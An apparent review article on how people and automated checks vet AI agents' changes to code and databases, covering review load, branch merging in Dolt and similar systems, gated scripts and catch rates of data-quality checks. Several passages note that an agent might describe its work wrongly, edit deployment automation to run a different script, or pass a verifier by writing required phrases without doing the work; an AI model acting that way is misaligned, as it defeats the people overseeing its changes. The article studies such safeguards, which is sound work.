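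Because more people were also writing code, the total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The remaining human reviews also became less likely to include comments. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and to have approved much of the additional work with little scrutiny. But a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so comments are only a rough measure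 of attention.

Despite all this, the usual signs of trouble changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. After AI-written changes, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This does not necessarily mean that the thinner review still caught the errors.

The figures don't show that. People revert a change only if they notice an error after the merge, trace it to the change and decide to undo it. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes used to contain an error, and reviewers stopped 6 of them. People later noticed and reverted 2 of the 4 that merged. Now reviewers are busier and stop only 2, so 8 errors merge. If people notice only a quarter of those, because they know less about code that nobody has read closely, they again revert 2. The revert rate is unchanged, but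 6 errors remain in production instead of 2.

The rate would also stay flat if the agents made fewer errors than the developers had and reviewers caught hardly any. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would need to know how many errors the changes contained before review. They could not infer this from the merge rate, which stays high if reviewers become more lenient.

He and colleagues treat the stable rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say the measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They studied a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and an explicit target, so other companies may fare differently.

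A flat revert rate would be even less informative for data than for code. Faulty code often crashes or stops a page from loading, but an order wrongly recorded as $12.50 causes no error message, and it may take an accountant to notice the mistake.

#### How much agent-written code people review

Studies of many projects report very different rates of human review. Duma and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), found no record of a human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations with AI projects, reports that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate for pull requests with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

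Part of the difference comes from how the results are counted. In *Comprehension Audits*, the gap disappears when the researchers weight the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for much of the unreviewed work. The review rate fell below 30% for the group the study calls fleet operators. It fell less, to 40%, among repositories that were active throughout. At the shop, the equivalent group would be the one or two engineers who run most of the agents, so a staff-wide average could hide what they merge.

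Projects also seem to choose which types of change to merge without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) compares types of change in projects that merge some work unreviewed. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes by humans, the rates varied only from 8% to 14%. This looks like sensible triage by risk. However, a weakened test can do more damage than expected, because it may let a later faulty change through.

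Several studies found that agents' work merges quickly. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests, of which 71.5% merged. The median time to a decision on those from OpenAI's Codex was less than an hour. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five agents merged faster on average than those from people, but those from four of the agents also drew more comments. The researchers suggest that Codex may get easier tasks, so a quick decision is not necessarily a careless one. More comments don't necessarily mean more human attention either, since bots wrote about half of the comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

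Reviewers seem to judge a pull request partly by who submitted it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that attributes of the submitter dominated the outcome, for people and agents alike. This may be reasonable if experienced contributors submit better work. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI in open-source projects, contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

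All of this evidence about data review is indirect, because none of these studies asked people to review changed tables. Reviewers at He and colleagues' company could read most changes in full, since the median AI-written change had 66 lines after the target was announced, but the shop's owner can see only a sample of hers. However, she can query the result and compare it with the payment ledger, while a code reviewer has to imagine what a program will do. Data review could turn out better or worse than code review, and finding out would take an experiment with errors planted in tables.

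### When agents produce more than people can review

Sheng and colleagues expect the same problem on data platforms. Under the heading "Verification will soon be the bottleneck" in the GitLake paper, they warn that if people have to review every analysis before it merges, agents will explore faster than people can verify. The company that He and colleagues studied is an early example of this problem in software development.

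One reply is to let people use results before anyone has decided which branch to merge. *Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Tagliabue, 2026) presents a prototype that answers a question from all the relevant branches at once. It borrows from supervaluationism, a philosophical theory that counts a vague statement as true if it is true under every acceptable way of making it precise. The prototype treats each branch as one such way.

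Suppose three agents repair the shop's orders on separate branches, and average daily revenue comes out at $238,900, $270,000 and $274,600. If the finance director asks whether it was above $200,000, the system returns "true" because all three figures are higher. If she asks about $250,000, it returns "mixed" because only two are higher. If she asks for the figure itself, it returns all three numbers with a short summary. For a list, such as the ten best customers, it shows where the branches differ.

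The prototype can save work when the branches share data. In Tagliabue's tests with 50 branches, one complex query ran 12 times faster than it did when the system queried each branch separately, while a simple count took twice as long. Yes-or-no questions took about 11 milliseconds however many branches there were, because the system stops as soon as two branches give different answers. If they all give the same answer, it has to check every branch. Tagliabue, who works at Bauplan, describes the tests as a small set, and the code is public.

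This relieves the reviewer only for questions that don't need a single answer. The refund system must have one amount for each order, so somebody still has to choose a branch. Agreement between branches is also weaker evidence than it looks. If all three agents had divided every amount above 1,000 by 100, the system would have wrongly reported to the director that average revenue was not above $250,000, and she would have seen no disagreement between the branches.

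The merge gate protects people only if they read from main. A director who takes her revenue figures from unmerged branches is using tables that no reviewer has approved and that may not have passed any checks. The system could limit the damage by including only branches that have passed the automated checks and labelling each answer as unreviewed.

Another response is to have AI do more of the review. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that is wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as an aircraft maintenance rule that requires two limits to be reached when either should trigger it. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much of the convention the reviewer could infer from the code. Reviewers could recognise a flat tax rate from the arithmetic. But when a function interpolated interest rates by the wrong method, the AI criticised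 something else and declared the function correct in all five reviews. The range was the same for reviewers from different model families.

Better models will infer more, but they can't infer a convention that appears nowhere in what they read. At the shop, someone has to write down which orders came in cents and that real orders can exceed $1,000. Once the task description includes this, an AI reviewer has a fair chance of finding the mistake, as do the owner and the agent that made it.

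Data on how AI review affects merging is less conclusive. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), pull requests that GitHub's Copilot reviewed were merged about 4.2% more often than those it didn't. For bot-written pull requests that Copilot reviewed, the merge rate was 21.5% lower. Projects may be rejecting poorer work from bots, but the figures don't show whether Copilot's reviews helped them recognise it.

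The company can also ask for fewer reviews and prepare each one better. He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity as deliberately as they plan output, by setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes may go without human review, and keeping track of what people no longer look at. If the shop's owner has five hours a week and needs 20 minutes per request, she can review 15. If a rule sends her 40, she will approve about 25 of them late or carelessly.

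Much of the preparation can be automatic. For the order correction, the platform could give the owner one page with the agent's statement, the expected and actual number of changed rows, and the largest amount before and after. Below these, it could show a random sample with product names and payments, then the tables that depend on orders. The agent could sort the changes into groups, such as orders from the faulty import and all others. If the first group had 40,000 rows and the second had 12,000, the owner would know which group to question. The grouping should come from a query she can inspect, because an agent that misunderstood the task may also describe its work wrongly.

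The shop could test whether this works by repeating Anthropic's experiment on itself. Once a month, an engineer would put a known error on a branch and send it to the owner among her normal requests. After a year, the shop would have 12 results, enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches most errors from one who catches almost none. The engineer should also add a hook that blocks the planted branch from being merged, in case the owner approves it.

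## Gating changes to live application databases

Bauplan can advise its customers to let only scheduled jobs write to main, because pipelines build lakehouse tables at set times. A website's database can change at any moment. Suppose customers' orders go directly into the shop's database, and the table's owner takes a day to review the agent's correction. During that day the shop receives about 4,000 new orders, and customers and staff edit 1,000 old ones. If the platform replaced the live table with the agent's branch, those orders and edits would be lost. If it refused every merge where the table had changed both on the branch and in the live database, as some lakehouse systems do, the correction would never go live.

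The platform therefore has to reconcile the branch with production row by row. If the 1,000 edits are spread evenly over the 2,000,000 orders, about 26 of them affect rows that the agent also changed. After a week's wait, the number is about 180. All other changes can merge without anyone's decision.

A merge also doesn't correct orders that arrive after the agent opens its branch. If the fault that recorded amounts in cents is still there, the shop will have new wrong amounts when it merges the correction, so an engineer should fix the fault first.

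### Which changes can wait for a merge

A migration changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a column for gift messages. It can wait for days, because the website doesn't use the new column until programmers release the code for it.

A bulk correction, such as the agent's change to 52,000 orders, can also wait, but until it is merged, the refund system keeps reading the wrong amounts and more conflicts build up each day.

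Most individual writes in day-to-day business cannot wait for a merge. If a customer-service agent cancels an order on a branch, the warehouse still reads main and ships the parcel. If a sales agent reserves the last camera on a branch, the website can sell the same camera to someone else before the merge.

The shop needs to control these writes as they happen. It can limit the agent to narrow functions, such as "cancel an unshipped order", and cap the refunds the agent may grant. It can also have a person confirm each write. *datasette-agent 0.3a0* (Willison, 2026) describes a tool that asks the user for approval before an AI assistant writes to a database, and that respects the user's own permissions. Such a prompt suits a single write better than a bulk correction, because the effect of adding one row is clear from the statement.

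### How Dolt merges rows and cells

Dolt is a database that applications can use much like MySQL or Postgres, two widely used databases, but it also keeps commits and branches of its tables. DoltHub's *Cell-level Three-way Merge in Dolt* (2020) explains how it merges them. Dolt compares main and the branch with their latest common commit, lists the rows that each side has changed since then, and matches the rows by primary key:

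1. If only one side has changed a row, Dolt takes that side's version.
2. If both sides have made the same change, Dolt keeps it.
3. If they have changed the row differently, Dolt compares it cell by cell, a cell being the value of one column in one row. It combines changes to different cells.
4. If both sides have set the same cell to different values, or one side has deleted the row and the other has edited it, Dolt reports a conflict.

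Suppose a customer has ordered one lamp for $45, which the database records as 4,500. The agent corrects the amount to 45 on its branch. The table shows three things that might happen to the same order on main before the merge.

| Change on main | Main | Agent's branch | Result of the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer changes the address | New address, amount 4,500 | Old address, amount 45 | New address, amount 45 |
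| The service team schedules a refund of half the amount | Refund due 2,250, amount 4,500 | Refund due 0, amount 45 | Refund due 2,250, amount 45 |
| The customer adds a second lamp | Quantity 2, amount 9,000 | Quantity 1, amount 45 | Conflict over the amount |

The address change merges correctly, which is the advantage of comparing cells.

With the second lamp, Dolt reports a conflict and stores the three versions of the row side by side for a person or program to choose between. By default, nobody can commit the merge until the conflict is resolved. DoltHub's *Conflicts* describes how to resolve it automatically by keeping either main's version or the branch's, but neither gives the correct amount of $90 for two lamps. Keeping main's version leaves the amount at 9,000. DoltHub's recipe for keeping the branch's version copies the whole row, so the amount becomes 45 and the quantity goes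 back to one, which cancels the customer's second lamp. Somebody has to enter 90 by hand, or the agent has to redo the correction from the latest main.

The refund is more dangerous because Dolt reports no conflict. Each side changed a different cell, and each version made sense by itself, but the merged row records a $2,250 refund on a $45 order. A check on the merged data could catch this if somebody has written a rule that no refund may exceed the order amount.

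#### Comparing whole rows instead

DoltHub acknowledged in its 2020 post that row-level conflicts suit some databases better. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a row-level system for MatrixOne, a database from the company where most of them work. If a table has a primary key, the system reports a conflict whenever both sides have changed the same row differently. Whoever merges chooses one of three policies in advance. FAIL aborts the merge, SKIP keeps production's version of each conflicting row, and ACCEPT takes the branch's version.

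With this system, both the scheduled refund and the harmless change of address would cause conflicts. For the address change, SKIP would leave the lamp at 4,500, and ACCEPT would correct the amount but send the parcel to the old address. FAIL would hold up all 52,000 corrections because of one customer's move. SKIP is probably the best choice for the shop, provided somebody gets a list of the skipped orders. At 26 a day, a person can correct them by hand.

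Gou and colleagues report that merging 100,000 changed rows into a 100 GB table took about 8 seconds, compared with more than 7 minutes for equivalent hand-written SQL. Speed is useful because customers keep writing to the database during the merge. The test merged a changed copy back into its original, but the paper doesn't describe any customers writing to the original at the same time.

#### Changes that look identical

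Dolt's second rule can produce wrong counts. Suppose the shop has 10 cameras, and a customer buys one on main while an agent records a telephone order for another on a branch. Both sides change the stock from 10 to 9. Dolt treats this as the same change and keeps 9, although only 8 cameras are left.

The same thing can happen without separate branches because, according to DoltHub's *Dolt's Extra Layers of Concurrency* (2026), Dolt also uses this merge when two clients write to one branch at the same time. DoltHub acknowledges that this exposes Dolt to "the lost update problem", in which one write silently cancels another. In MySQL, according to DoltHub's *Dolt Concurrent Transaction Example* (2023), the second update to a row waits for the first and then works from the new value, which would give the correct 8. A shop moving its live database to Dolt for the merge gate should first check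 how its software updates stock counts.

#### Review and adoption

DoltHub's *Previewing Merge Conflicts* (2025) announced a way for reviewers to see conflicts before they merge, in SQL and in pull requests on the web. The preview would show the owner of the orders table the order with the second lamp, but not the one with the scheduled refund, because Dolt doesn't count the refund case as a conflict. To find cases like it, she would have to list the roughly 26 rows that both sides have changed. More conflicts may appear after she looks, so she should check again just before merging.

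A merge that changes a table's structure needs extra care. If both sides have changed the type of the orders table's amount column in incompatible ways, Dolt's automatic resolution takes the entire table from one side, including its rows. On a live database, choosing the agent's branch would remove every order customers had placed since the agent created the branch.

A new rule added on an agent's branch must also hold for rows added to main since the branch was created. DoltHub's *Data Merge is Different* (2023) explains that the first several versions of Dolt's merge checked only the incoming branch's changes. If the agent's branch added a rule that no amount may exceed $4,000, and a customer had just placed an order for $4,200 on main, those versions would not have checked the order against the rule.

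For most companies, the larger obstacle is that their data is in another database. DoltHub's *When NOT to Use Dolt as Your Database* (2025) advises against Dolt for companies that can't migrate, and says that making full use of Dolt's version control requires changes to the application. Dolt also can't spread a very large database over many computers, which some competitors can. A company can keep its MySQL or Postgres database and have Dolt maintain a copy with a full history. The copy helps with audits and rollbacks, but it isn't a merge gate, because agents' writes reach the original database first.

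Independent tests have found performance problems too. In *BranchBench*, Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that none of five systems, including Dolt and Neon, completed a benchmark of agents' branching. But the shop's correction needs only one branch, whereas agents exploring a problem may create thousands. *BranchBench* also assumes that nobody else is using the database, so it doesn't test the shop's main difficulty, merging into a table that customers are changing.

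### Branches that are copies

Several database services offer "branches" that are really separate copies of a database. An agent can test a change on the copy without affecting customers, but the word "branch" suggests a way back that may not exist. The current documentation describes the following options:

| System | Moving structure changes to production | Moving data changes to production |
|---|---|---|
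| Dolt | Merge | Merge by row and cell |
| Neon | Run the migration on production | No merge |
| PlanetScale for MySQL | Deploy request | No merge |
| PlanetScale for Postgres | Repeat the change by hand | No merge |
| Netlify | Publish the migration with the code | Apply selected rows, in small databases |

#### Neon

Neon's *Move changes from a branch to production* states that Neon cannot automatically merge branches that have diverged. Users can copy selected rows from a branch into production with SQL. In Neon's example, if a row already exists in production, the copy overwrites the chosen column regardless of its current value. If the shop copied the lamp's amount this way, the order for two lamps would cost $45.

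The user can also replace the whole production database. Neon describes how a team can take a snapshot of its development branch and restore it onto production, which interrupts connections only briefly. Any customer writes missing from the snapshot are lost. Neon considers this acceptable if production is read-only or the team can discard its data, but a shop's orders meet neither condition.

The agent can't easily bring its branch up to date either. According to Neon's *Reset from parent*, a reset replaces everything on the branch with production's latest state, so the agent would lose its correction and have to run it again.

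Neon argues that there is no safe way to merge two diverged database states, while DoltHub sells Dolt, a database that merges them. Both are partly right, as the lamp order shows. Dolt can combine most rows correctly, but it can't detect that a refund was calculated from an amount that the other branch has since corrected.

#### PlanetScale's deploy requests

PlanetScale's *Deploy requests* describes a process like a pull request for migrations on its MySQL service. It gates only changes to a database's structure. The agent makes the change on a development branch and opens a deploy request, which shows how the branch differs from production. PlanetScale checks for errors, conflicts and possible data loss. A company can require an administrator's approval, and administrators can't approve their own requests unless the company has only one administrator.

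PlanetScale then copies each affected table, changes the copy's structure and keeps its data in sync with the original. When the data in both tables match, it quickly swaps them. Customers can keep placing orders throughout because their writes also reach the copy.

For 30 minutes after the swap, an engineer can undo the change and keep nearly everything customers have written in the meantime. This is better than the usual revert in a lakehouse, which removes new rows along with the bad change. But if the engineer removes the new column for gift messages, for example, the messages customers have already entered in it are lost. PlanetScale also offers a faster kind of deployment that nobody can undo, so the shop should not let its agent choose that option.

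None of this covers the agent's 52,000 corrections. PlanetScale's *Data Branching®* says that a branch can start with production's data from the latest backup, but the company doesn't sync data between the two, so a deploy request won't copy the corrected amounts to production. PlanetScale's Postgres service has no deploy requests, and PlanetScale's *Branching* says that its users have to repeat even structure changes by hand.

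#### Netlify's selected rows

Netlify, a web-hosting company, lets users move data from a branch into production. Netlify's *Data changes* describes a screen that lists the rows a branch has added or modified. The user selects which rows to move, and Netlify writes them to production in a single transaction. This process never deletes production rows.

Netlify compares the branch only with current production, while Dolt also compares both with their common starting point. If the customer with the lamp has changed her address in production, Netlify lists the order as modified but can't determine which side made which change. Applying the branch's row would correct the amount but also restore her old address.

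Sequential order numbers cause a similar problem. If an agent adds a test order on the branch and a customer places a real one, both may become order 2,000,001. Netlify would show them as one modified row, and applying that change would replace the customer's order with the test. Netlify warns about this and suggests random identifiers, which almost never collide. The feature is also limited to 50,000 rows across the whole branch, far too few for the shop's 2,000,000 orders.

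### Reviewing a script instead of a branch

Where no data merge exists, the agent can submit a script for somebody else to run. In the shop's case, the script is one SQL statement:

`UPDATE orders SET amount = amount / 100 WHERE amount > 1000`

A gate for such scripts could work as follows:

1. The agent runs the script on a recent copy of production and records how many rows it changes.
2. Automated checks examine both the script and the changed copy.
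3. The table's owner reviews the script and the data diff from the copy.
4. A separate process, with a password that the agent doesn't have, starts a transaction on production and runs the approved script.
5. The process counts the affected rows. If the count is within the approved limit, it commits the transaction. Otherwise it rolls everything back.

Common tools already cover much of this. Bytebase says its checks can flag an update without a condition, which would change every row in the table. The agent's statement has a condition, so it would pass that check. Bytebase also supports approval flows and attaches a rollback plan. For the fourth step, Neon gives an example in which GitHub automatically runs a migration after its pull request merges. GitHub stores the production password as a secret, so the migration's author never needs it. The agent must not be able to edit that automation,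 or it could make it run a different script with the same password.

#### When production has changed since the review

When the owner reviews a data branch, she approves particular changed rows, but when she reviews a script, she approves an instruction that the database later applies to whatever rows it finds. Suppose she tests the agent's script on a copy on Monday and misses the mistake, and the process runs it on Tuesday. The shop has received 24 new orders above $1,000 since then, so the script now changes 52,024 rows. That is within a limit of 52,500, so the change goes through and ruins 24 orders that were not in the copy.

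A row limit works well against a script that suddenly matches half the table, but not against one that matches slightly more rows than before. The copy may also be older than the owner thinks. If it comes from last night's backup, it lacks a day's orders when she begins her review.

Applying the script to current data can also be an advantage. For the customer who added a second lamp, the script reads 9,000 and correctly writes 90. Dolt reports a conflict in this case because it has only the result of the agent's calculation, not the calculation itself.

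The shop can decide in advance which rows may change by having the agent submit a list instead of a general rule. Each line gives an order number, the old amount and the new amount, and the process writes the new amount only if the order still has the old one. For the lamp, the line is "if the amount is 4,500, change it to 45". The customer's new address is kept because the process writes only the amount. If she has added a second lamp, the amount is 9,000, so the process skips the order and reports it. The 24 new orders don't change because they aren't on the list.

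The scheduled refund would still get through, because the amount is 4,500 as expected. To catch it, the line would also have to check that no refund is due. In general, the list has to cover every value the correction depends on, and the agent or the reviewer has to know which values those are.

A list of rows works well for correcting existing data. It is less useful for a migration, which has to apply to every row, including those added after the review. If the migration adds a rule and an order that arrived after the review breaks it, an ordinary database normally rejects the migration, and an engineer can deal with the order before trying again. PlanetScale's deploy requests are less strict about references between tables. They can add a rule that each order must belong to a customer even if some existing orders don't, and they leave those orders unchanged.

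#### Running the script while customers are writing

A transaction that changes 52,000 orders can also delay customers, because in MySQL nobody else can edit those orders until the transaction ends. Working in batches of 1,000 would shorten each wait, but the correction would no longer be all-or-nothing. If the 30th of 52 batches fails, 29,000 orders have new amounts and 23,000 do not. The process can safely start again if it uses a list of old and new amounts, because it skips the orders it has already corrected. If it uses a rule such as "divide the amounts of these orders by 100", a second run would divide the corrected amounts again, turning $45 into 45 cents.

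The list also lets an engineer undo a correction that turns out to be wrong. Swapping the old and new amounts and rerunning the correction restores each order that still has the amount the agent gave it. New orders and later edits remain in place, so the shop doesn't have to roll back the whole database.

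## How well automated checks catch harmful changes

The shop relies on automated checks to stop most harmful changes, whether it merges a branch or runs a reviewed script. Anyone with suitable test cases can measure how many harmful changes the checks stop, but the companies that sell merge gates have published little about this. The best figures come from research on data quality, where most errors have ordinary causes and no agent is involved.

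### What a test has to measure

To test automated checks, evaluators need a set of changes already labeled harmful or sound. The catch rate is the share of harmful changes that the checks block, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that they block. Evaluators have to report both rates, because a gate can get a perfect catch rate by blocking every merge or avoid all false alarms by allowing every merge.

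Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 merges, of which 20 are harmful. The checks catch 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly stop 5% of the rest.

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 stopped merges are harmful, so an engineer who looks into a refusal finds a real problem about one time in four. This share, called the precision of the checks, depends on how common harmful changes are. If the agents improve and only 2 merges in 1,000 are harmful, the same checks still stop about 50 sound ones, and precision falls to about 3%. Precision measured at one company is therefore a poor guide to precision at another.

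The 4 harmful merges that pass the checks go to a reviewer, along with the 931 sound ones. If she catches half of all harmful merges and her misses are independent of the checks' misses, 2 reach production. If she tends to miss the same merges as the checks, up to 4 do. Such overlap is plausible because an incorrect order amount of $12.50, for example, is within the usual range, so it passes a range check and looks normal to a person.

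A useful test needs more cases than many studies have. A researcher needs about 60 harmful changes to measure a catch rate of 80% to within 10 percentage points, and about 1,800 sound changes to measure a false alarm rate of 5% to within 1 point. The results should also distinguish between kinds of error, because a gate that catches every misspelt product category but misses every wrong bank account could still have a catch rate of 80%. Someone has to inspect a sample of the merges that passed as well, since planted errors cover only the mistakes the tester thought of.

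### Bauplan's pipeline-repair experiment

Tagliabue and Greco tested their design on a fault that data engineers had met in practice. Around the release of NumPy 2.0, a mismatch between NumPy and pandas, two widely used Python packages, crashed programs that used pandas 2.0. The experiment's script recreated the mismatch by launching a pipeline that failed, then tasked an agent with repairing it.

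The agent worked in a loop, reading logs, querying tables and starting runs until it had an answer for the verifier to check. Tagliabue and Greco found that success rates, costs and the number of steps varied greatly between models. Even when some models, such as GPT-5-mini, failed to repair the pipeline, the lakehouse showed "no disruption or unsafe behavior".

The experiment is, as described, a feasibility demonstration. It tests isolation, or whether a failing agent can disturb production. If the repair fails, the pipeline probably still crashes, leaving no complete set of tables to merge. Production could therefore have stayed intact even if the verifier had accepted everything.

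The experiment could measure the catch rate only if it included repairs that run without an error but produce wrong tables. The pipeline processes New York taxi trips, so an agent might get it running again by dropping every trip that causes an error. The verifier would then have to detect the missing trips. Tagliabue and Greco don't report how many runs they made or how often the verifier rejected a branch. Their result supports the second premise, that a branch cannot affect production before the merge, but provides little evidence about whether checks catch harmful writes.

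### Checking writes by their effects

*Skill Issues* (Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Bauplan staff and researchers at two universities, has many more cases. Its goal was to improve "skills", text files that teach an agent how to use a system. A language model generated 780 tasks, each with its own verifier. In 415 of the tasks, the agent has to write data, for example by importing a file, building a pipeline or repairing a table.

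For each task, the test system opens a separate branch, records the starting commit, lets the agent work and then runs the verifier. The verifier looks at three things:

- **The agent's actions.** It searches the record for commands that the task requires or forbids.
- **The state of the data.** It compares branches, commits and tables with what the task should have produced.
- **The agent's answer.** It looks for required phrases, and another language model grades the rest.

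In one task, the agent must create a table of passenger numbers between each pair of New York subway stations. The verifier confirms that the table exists on the agent's branch and not on main, and that it has the right columns. It then calculates the correct table from the source data and compares the two in full. The agent can write the query in any way, because this comparison checks only the result. It would also catch an error that left the row count and ranges unchanged.

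At the shop, such a verifier could add up the orders itself and compare the totals with the agent's daily revenue table. This would catch a mistake in the revenue calculation but not the 12,000 wrong orders, because both calculations would start from them. The method also requires someone to know the correct calculation. Writing an independent version is worthwhile for a pipeline that runs every night, but for a one-off repair, a shop that already had the correct calculation could just run it.

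Schneider and colleagues score the agent by the share of checks that its work passes. A program repeatedly rewrote the skills and kept the versions that scored best. In the current version of the paper, the score on tasks held back for the final test rose by up to 28.6% for a single skill and by 12.0% on average over all six. In the workshop copy, which has 683 tasks, they report a gain of 31.9%, but that averages only the skills they managed to improve. The workshop copy also started with skills that people had curated, while the current version started with bare skeletons. In both versions, they tested one model in one coding tool and call the evidence preliminary.

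These gains show that agents passed more checks, but not that the checks were good. An agent whose work passes 9 of 10 checks instead of 7 scores higher, although a merge gate would refuse it both times. A verifier that accepts wrong work also raises the score. Experts inspected a sample of the verifiers for this weakness, but the paper doesn't report how many wrong results passed. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about customer-support tickets must contain the words "distribution of ticket categories", which an agent could write without counting a single ticket. The task therefore adds a second check, in which a language model looks for actual figures.

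### Results from planted errors

Studies of data quality come closer to measuring a catch rate. Gargouri and Reza (2026), in *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance*, planted 16 errors in tables of English football matches. A basic set of tests found 7 of them. It found all 4 errors in a group of missing and duplicate identifiers, none of the 6 in a group that included missing team names and invalid match statuses, and 3 of the 6 in a mixed group. An expanded set written by people found all 16, as did the basic set combined with tests written by GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model.

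The basic tests' failure is the more informative result. A company could run them before every merge, see them pass and still miss a whole class of errors. The perfect scores are weaker evidence because the tables had at most 100 rows and the researchers audited the AI-written tests on the same batches of errors they had used to generate them. Even in an ideal test, 16 catches out of 16 would be consistent with a true catch rate of 83%. Gargouri and Reza give no false alarm rate. They classed only 9 of the 25 AI-written tests as useful, while 4 repeated existing tests and 12 ran correctly but added little.

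*Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) shows how the catch rate depends on the number of false alarms a company will accept. The researchers gave language models rows with known errors and had them write rules for Great Expectations, a popular open-source tool for checking data. Rules that raised no false alarms found at least half of the faulty rows in four of five datasets. In the fifth, a set of tax records, accepting 6 false alarms raised the share found by about 70 percentage points, to 99.58%. In a set of flight records, a looser limit raised the share by only 9 points and produced far more false alarms. Using one threshold for every table would therefore be a poor choice.

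The rules might raise some false alarms on new data even at the strictest setting, because the researchers selected them on the same test data used for these results. More importantly, a rule finds only the kind of error someone wrote it for. Austrian Post, which took part in the study, has had trouble with addresses where Lienz and Linz are mixed up. Both are real cities, so a rule that checks only for valid city names accepts either.

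The models' rules did worst on contradictions between columns, such as a postal code that exists but doesn't belong to the city next to it. Their F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.4 for contradictions and 0.87 for values with unwanted extra text. The shop's $12.50 camera is also a contradiction, because a normal price is attached to a real product it doesn't belong to.

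The models in that study were small enough for the researchers to run themselves, and stronger ones may write better rules. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on finding rules that connect columns. A workflow that tested and revised each candidate rule raised precision and catch rate for one family of rules from 0.44 to at least 0.96. For rules about linear relationships, such as a total that equals the sum of its parts, Claude Sonnet 5's catch rate rose from 0.63 to 0.92. The two studies used different data and tests, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the high scores in the second study suggest that a program can find many contradictions once it has the right rule. At the shop, the rule would need a second column to compare the amount with, such as the product's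 list price.

Checks also often miss queries that return the right rows the wrong number of times. If a customer appears twice in the customers table, a query that joins it to orders counts each of her orders twice and overstates daily revenue. *ModularSQL* (2026) evaluated a detector for faulty AI-written queries, which flagged only 35% to 43% of these mistakes. Its designers had prioritised avoiding false alarms over catching more errors. The detector's alarms were always right when a query crashed or returned nothing. The evaluated queries only read data, but pipelines use the same kind of query to build tables.

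### Checks that learn from past data

A company with thousands of pipelines cannot write rules for every column by hand. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft system that derives the rules from earlier runs. If a table has had exactly 50 rows in every past run, one for each US state, a run that produces 10 rows is probably faulty.

The researchers tested the system on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's production pipelines, each with 60 consecutive runs. To measure false alarms, they showed it the real next batch of data 60,000 times and counted every alarm as false. They assumed that engineers would have noticed and fixed a faulty batch, and a manual check of a sample found no errors. Companies had documented too few past incidents to measure the catch rate from them, so the researchers replaced the next batch with a similar column from another table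 40,000 times. In a second test, they planted ten common types of error.

Amazon's Deequ and Google's TensorFlow Data Validation, two established tools, raised few false alarms with their recommended settings but missed many errors. Microsoft's system did better overall. In numeric columns, it did worst on errors that changed or deleted single digits, because these may barely affect the column's distribution. Such an error could turn a $1,250 order into a $1,150 one.

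The researchers aimed for a false alarm rate as low as 0.01%. At that rate, a company that checks 10,000 columns a day would get about one false alarm a day, compared with 100 at a rate of 1%. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method at Meta that alerted engineers whenever the share of filled-in values in a column fell by more than 30%. The alerts were wrong so often that engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. Its replacement, GATE, groups related columns and compares each day with several earlier ones. On Instagram's data, GATE's precision was on average 2.1 times that of the comparison method.

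Meta's team counted a day's data as corrupted only if a model trained on it performed worse. This ties the test to actual harm, so a broken column that makes no difference doesn't count as a missed error. A test of merge gates could do the same by estimating what each bad change would have done to refunds, reports or customers.

Both systems suit data that arrives regularly. They suit repairs poorly because they learn from past data, which is what needs repairing. A correct repair of the shop's orders would sharply lower the average amount, as the agent's faulty repair does, so a check trained on main would raise an alarm for either one. If the shop knows when the fault began, it could train the check on orders from before then.

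### Benchmarks of agents that write to databases

Researchers recently began testing agents on changing data as well as querying it. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), agents carry out office tasks through simulated versions of services such as Slack and Box. The benchmark compares copies of the underlying database taken before and after each task. *DiagDBench* (2026) gives agents a faulty database and up to 20 actions to find the cause and submit repair code. It tested eight agents, one of them based on GPT-6 Astra, on 454 cases.

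*MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can predict which records a condition will match before it runs the query. Each of the 300 items combines three or four known pitfalls, and the correct answers come from a real database. The items involve only reading data, but an agent that misjudges a condition in a query is likely to misjudge it in an update too. The shop's agent made this kind of mistake when its condition matched 52,000 orders instead of 40,000.

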